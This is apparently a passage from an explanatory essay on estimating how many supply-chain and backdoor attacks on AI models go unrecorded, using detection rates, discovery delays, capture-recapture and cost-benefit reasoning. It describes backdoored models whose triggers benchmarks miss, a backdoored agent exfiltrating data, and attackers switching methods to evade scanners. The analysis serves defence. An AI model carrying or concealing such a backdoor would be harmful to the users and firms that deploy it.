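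The same applies to AI attacks. At q = 0.02, the record would be empty 82% of the time after ten attacks and 13% of the time after 100. If there had been no attacks, it would always be empty. A low q makes it harder to rule out a high rate, but anyone who thinks the rate is high needs other evidence.

More detailed counts don't always help. If popular packages have more recorded attacks than obscure ones, the reason may be that attackers prefer them or that more users notice tampering. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) explains that its model can't automatically determine whether a factor like popularity affects the events or the reporting. Researchers need some counts that they know to be complete, or a good independent estimate of the reporting probability, which the paper used for tuberculosis. The closest thing to a complete count in AI is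 a laboratory's search of its own test logs, which covers only accidents.

### Attacks that nobody has found yet

Even attacks that will eventually enter the record may not be there yet. Suppose attacks occur evenly over T months and take m months on average to discover. If an undiscovered attack is equally likely to come to light in any month, the share that people know about at the end is

1 − (m/T) × (1 − e^(−T/m))

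With an invented mean delay of 12 months and a period of 24 months, this is

1 − 0.5 × (1 − e^(−2)) ≈ 0.57

so people would know about 57% of the attacks. To correct the earlier bounds, we multiply q by 0.57. The upper bound then rises from 6 to about 11 at q = 0.5, and from 150 to about 264 at q = 0.02.

The delay also creates a false trend. In this example, people have learned of 77% of the first year's attacks but only 37% of the second year's, so a steady rate of attacks would look as if it had fallen by about half. If attacks were doubling each year, people would have learned of only 47% of all attacks by the end of the second year.

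An analyst can't estimate the mean delay from the known cases alone, because their delays are too short on average. In this example, their mean delay is only 5.7 months, and an analyst who put that into the formula would wrongly conclude that more than three-quarters of the attacks were known.

If the mean delay is 12 months, people discover only about 22% of attacks within three months, so a company that deletes its logs after 90 days would usually discover an attack too late to investigate it.

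### Clustered victims and adapting attackers

The Poisson model assumes that attacks occur independently, but a supply-chain attack usually reaches many victims through one supplier. For example, the Trivy and LiteLLM campaign exposed about 2,500 organisations.

If 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of being attacked in a given year, and the attacks are independent, the chance that no firm is attacked is 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000. If the risk instead comes from a 10% chance of one compromise that hits 100 of the firms, each firm's risk is still 1%, but nine years out of ten pass without a victim. A year without attacks is therefore strong evidence against a 1% risk in the first case but very weak evidence in the second.

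If 1,000 firms all depend on the same supplier, a year of their records may provide little more evidence than a single observation. Observing many suppliers over several years would be more useful.

Clustering also affects q. If each victim has a 2% chance of noticing an attack, an attack on one firm has a 2% chance of discovery. An attack on 100 firms has a chance of

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

This assumes that the victims would notice independently. If all 100 run the same benchmark on the same backdoored model, and the benchmark doesn't contain the trigger, they are no more likely to find the backdoor than one firm is.

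The estimate also depends on what counts as one attack. According to TechRadar, attackers used 175 Hugging Face accounts to host the 3,501 Spaces that advertised fake game cheats, and they created all the pages on the same day. These Spaces count as one campaign when estimating how often attackers start a new one. Treating them as 3,501 independent attacks would make the estimate look far more precise than it is.

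JFrog found at least three waves of activity by the same attackers. It thinks they expected each batch of pages to last only a couple of days and prepared the next one in the meantime. A simple model that treats removal as the end of an attack therefore doesn't fit this case.

Attackers can also change q by choosing methods that defenders are less likely to detect. After ReversingLabs reported the deliberately broken pickle files, Hugging Face improved its scanner to catch them (Help Net Security, 2025). Attackers who want to keep using the site now have a reason to try another method.

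Suppose attackers carry out 100 attacks in a year with a method that has a q of 0.5, and about 50 enter the record. The next year they use a method with a q of 0.02 for 80 of their 100 attacks. The record would then hold

20 × 0.5 + 80 × 0.02 = 11.6

or about 12 attacks. Recorded attacks have fallen by about three-quarters, although the attackers were just as active. The company that makes the scanner could easily mistake this for success. Some attackers may really give up when detection improves, so a fall in the record doesn't prove that they have changed methods either.

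### How to measure q

The count depends on both q and the rate, so someone has to measure q independently. The simplest way is to plant test cases. A hub could upload 50 models with harmless backdoors, without telling the people who normally check for backdoors, and count how many those people report. If they reported 10, the detection rate would be 20%, though with only 50 tests the true rate could be from about 10% to 34%. If every detected attack were then recorded, the bound on real attacks would be 3/0.2 = 15, with a range from about 9 to 30.

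If they found none of the 50, the detection rate would be at most 3/50, or 6%, by the rule of three. The upper bound on attacks would then be at least 3/0.06 = 50.

Planted cases measure only part of q, because they don't show whether a real victim would disclose the attack publicly. They also have to resemble real attacks, and the backdoors Microsoft planted to test its scanner may have been easier to find than an attacker's. Any test on a public site also needs safeguards to protect users who download a planted model.

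Claude's malicious package on PyPI was an accidental test of this kind. It was noticed, but it would probably have stayed out of the public record if Anthropic had not searched its logs.

Random audits don't require inventing attacks. An auditor picks models or companies at random and examines them thoroughly, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) comes fairly close to this. The researchers collected PyTorch and Keras models from Hugging Face and ran a tool that monitors what a model does to the computer. The tool flagged 23 of 77,974 model files, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious. Some ran operating-system commands, and others gave an outsider remote control of the machine.

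That is about 295 malicious files per million, compared with Düzgün's 22 malicious GGUF repositories per million. The two rates measure different things, because Düzgün looked for poisoned templates and attached programs in a different file format, while these researchers chose repositories by keyword and by whether they were last updated in 2025. Their 23 files might also come from a few accounts. But the result shows that a scan for one kind of attack can give a very low rate while another kind is more common on the same site. The manual check supports the 23 detections but can't show how many malicious files the tool missed.

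To have a 95% chance of including at least one attack, a random audit needs a sample of about three divided by the attack rate. At 22 attacks per million repositories, that is about 136,000 repositories, too many for anyone to examine thoroughly by hand. Concentrating on widely used models would be more practical, because an attack on them would do the most damage. However, attackers can inflate download counts to make a model look widely used.

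An audit can also come too late to find an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes flaws, now fixed, in a library that loads image-generating models. An attacker could exploit one of them by changing a model's settings in the roughly 0.3 seconds between a security check and the loading of the code. The attacker could briefly publish malicious settings for a popular model, catch some users who happened to be in that window, and then restore the original settings, so an auditor who examined only the current files would find nothing wrong.

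Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two searches to estimate what both missed. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains that biologists use it to count animals. They catch and tag some, release them, and later see how many of a second catch have tags. Suppose one scanner finds 40 malicious models and another finds 30, with 12 in common. The second scanner found 12 of the first scanner's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all malicious models, the total is

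40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the scanners found 58 different models, so this estimate implies that another 42 are still undiscovered.

The calculation depends on the scanners working independently. If both look for the same signs, they tend to catch the same models, and the estimate is too low. Suppose another 100 malicious models show none of those signs. The scanners would still find 40 and 30 with 12 in common, and the estimate would still be 100 when the true number is 200. If the scanners instead specialise in different file formats, they find few models in common, and the estimate is too high.

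Real scanners are often far from independent. VirusTotal is a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. Research cited in *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020) found that 16 of those programs were closely related, and six of the 16 gave nearly identical labels for 98% of the files. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested nine scanners on 194 known passwords and keys exposed by websites. All nine missed the same 27 (13.9%), which people found only by examining the sites manually. A capture–recapture estimate based on those scanners could not have accounted for the 27.

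It may help to compare many scanners instead of two. *Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2018) estimates how often antivirus programs are wrong by comparing their verdicts, without knowing which files are malicious. With 47 programs, it put Kaspersky's false-alarm rate at about 19%. With four well-known programs, the estimate was 6%. The paper treats the estimate from 47 programs as correct, which is reasonable only if those programs don't share the same mistakes. There are probably too few independent scanners of AI models to make the same kind of comparison.

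Scanner companies could already help by publishing which models they flagged instead of only how many. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) gives a method for estimating the defect rate when inspectors report only totals, but says the estimates should be more precise when inspectors also report which defects they both found. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), a study of a tool that monitors models while they run, is a good example of fuller reporting. Its researchers reported four real malware samples to Hugging Face and published details of every malicious model the tool detected, so others can check for overlap with their own findings.

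Repeated reports of the same attack can help estimate how many attacks go unreported. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) uses repeated reports to study how often city residents report problems. The first report shows that a problem exists, and the later ones show how quickly people report it. As a simple model, suppose the number of reports per attack follows a Poisson distribution. If the average is half a report, 61% of attacks receive none, and 77% of the reported ones have only one. If the average is three reports, only 5% of attacks go unreported, and 16% of the reported ones have only one. So if nearly every known attack of a given type has just one independent finder, many others of that type have probably gone unreported.

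PyPI received 13 reports about the LiteLLM attack, which suggests that a similar attack on a popular package would rarely go unreported. But the reports may not have been independent, because the first user to raise the alarm had also posted a warning on Reddit. We also can't use the number of reports to estimate how often backdoored weights go unreported until someone reports a case.

### Whether a safeguard is worth its cost

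A company deciding whether to buy a safeguard doesn't need a precise estimate of the number of attacks. It needs to know whether the reduction in risk is worth the price. Suppose a service that tests models before use costs $50,000 a year, and a successful attack would cost the company $20 million. The service pays for itself if it lowers the annual probability of an attack by at least

$50,000 / $20,000,000 = 0.0025

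or 0.25 percentage points. These costs are invented, and a company that a $20 million loss would bankrupt might reasonably pay more, as it would for insurance.

Suppose also that 1,000 similar firms had no recorded case in the past year. The 95% upper bound on the annual risk per firm is

3 / (1,000 × q)

which is 0.6% at q = 0.5 and 15% at q = 0.02. Both are above 0.25%, so the empty record alone doesn't rule out the purchase. At a risk of 0.6%, the service would have to prevent about 42% of attacks to pay for itself. At 15%, it would have to prevent less than 2%. If the firms share suppliers, the true upper bounds could be much higher than these, because the 1,000 firms would not be independent.

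But the company shouldn't expect a risk just because the record can't exclude it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using an upper bound out of caution can backfire in a decision like this. The average risk matters more, and with a flat prior it is a third of the upper bound, or 0.2% at q = 0.5 and 5% at q = 0.02. At 0.2%, even a service that stopped every attack wouldn't be worth $50,000.

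A flat prior gives a lot of weight to high risks, so it helps to try a more realistic one. Suppose the company thinks the annual risk is either practically zero or 2%, and that q is 0.02. A 2% risk would mean about 20 attacks among the 1,000 firms, with an average of 0.4 recorded. The chance of an empty record would then be e^(−0.4), or 67%.

If the company started with a 50% probability that the risk is 2%, the empty record lowers that probability to 40%. The average risk is then 0.8%, and the service pays for itself if it prevents at least 31% of attacks. A sceptical company that started at 10% would end at 7%, with an average risk of 0.14%, which is too low to justify the service. A service that stops every attack is worth buying only if the starting probability is above about 18%.

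If q were 0.5, a 2% risk would have produced about ten recorded attacks, so an empty record would all but rule it out. Both companies would then save their money. When the decision depends this much on q, it may be better to spend some of the money on measuring q, perhaps with other firms, since they would all benefit from the answer.

Some safeguards are easier to justify because they also stop attacks known to be common. A lock file records the exact version of every package a program uses. According to FutureSearch, an existing lock file protected companies in March unless they updated it while the infected LiteLLM versions were online. Jeremy Powell of the software company Sumo Logic told Infosecurity Magazine that the defences that mattered were "the unglamorous ones", such as restricting outgoing connections and managing passwords and keys carefully. Restricting outgoing connections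 could also stop a backdoored agent from sending stolen data to an unknown server.

Suppose a $50,000 safeguard already saves a company $40,000 a year by preventing ordinary attacks. Protection against backdoors then has to justify only the remaining $10,000, so the safeguard needs to reduce the risk of a backdoor by only 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.25. The company could reasonably buy the safeguard even if it thought backdoors were quite unlikely.

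The opposite mistake is to treat an empty record as proof that attacks are well hidden. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. No one can therefore refute the claim that a safeguard is necessary, so people can keep adding precautions against attacks they have only imagined.

Bayes' rule shows where the reasoning goes wrong. In the earlier example, no attacks and five attacks were equally likely, and so were q values of 0.5 and 0.02. If five attacks did happen, an empty record makes it about 97% likely that q is 0.02. So it is correct to say that if there were attacks, they were probably hard to detect. But the empty record also lowers the probability that there were any attacks from 50% to 32%.
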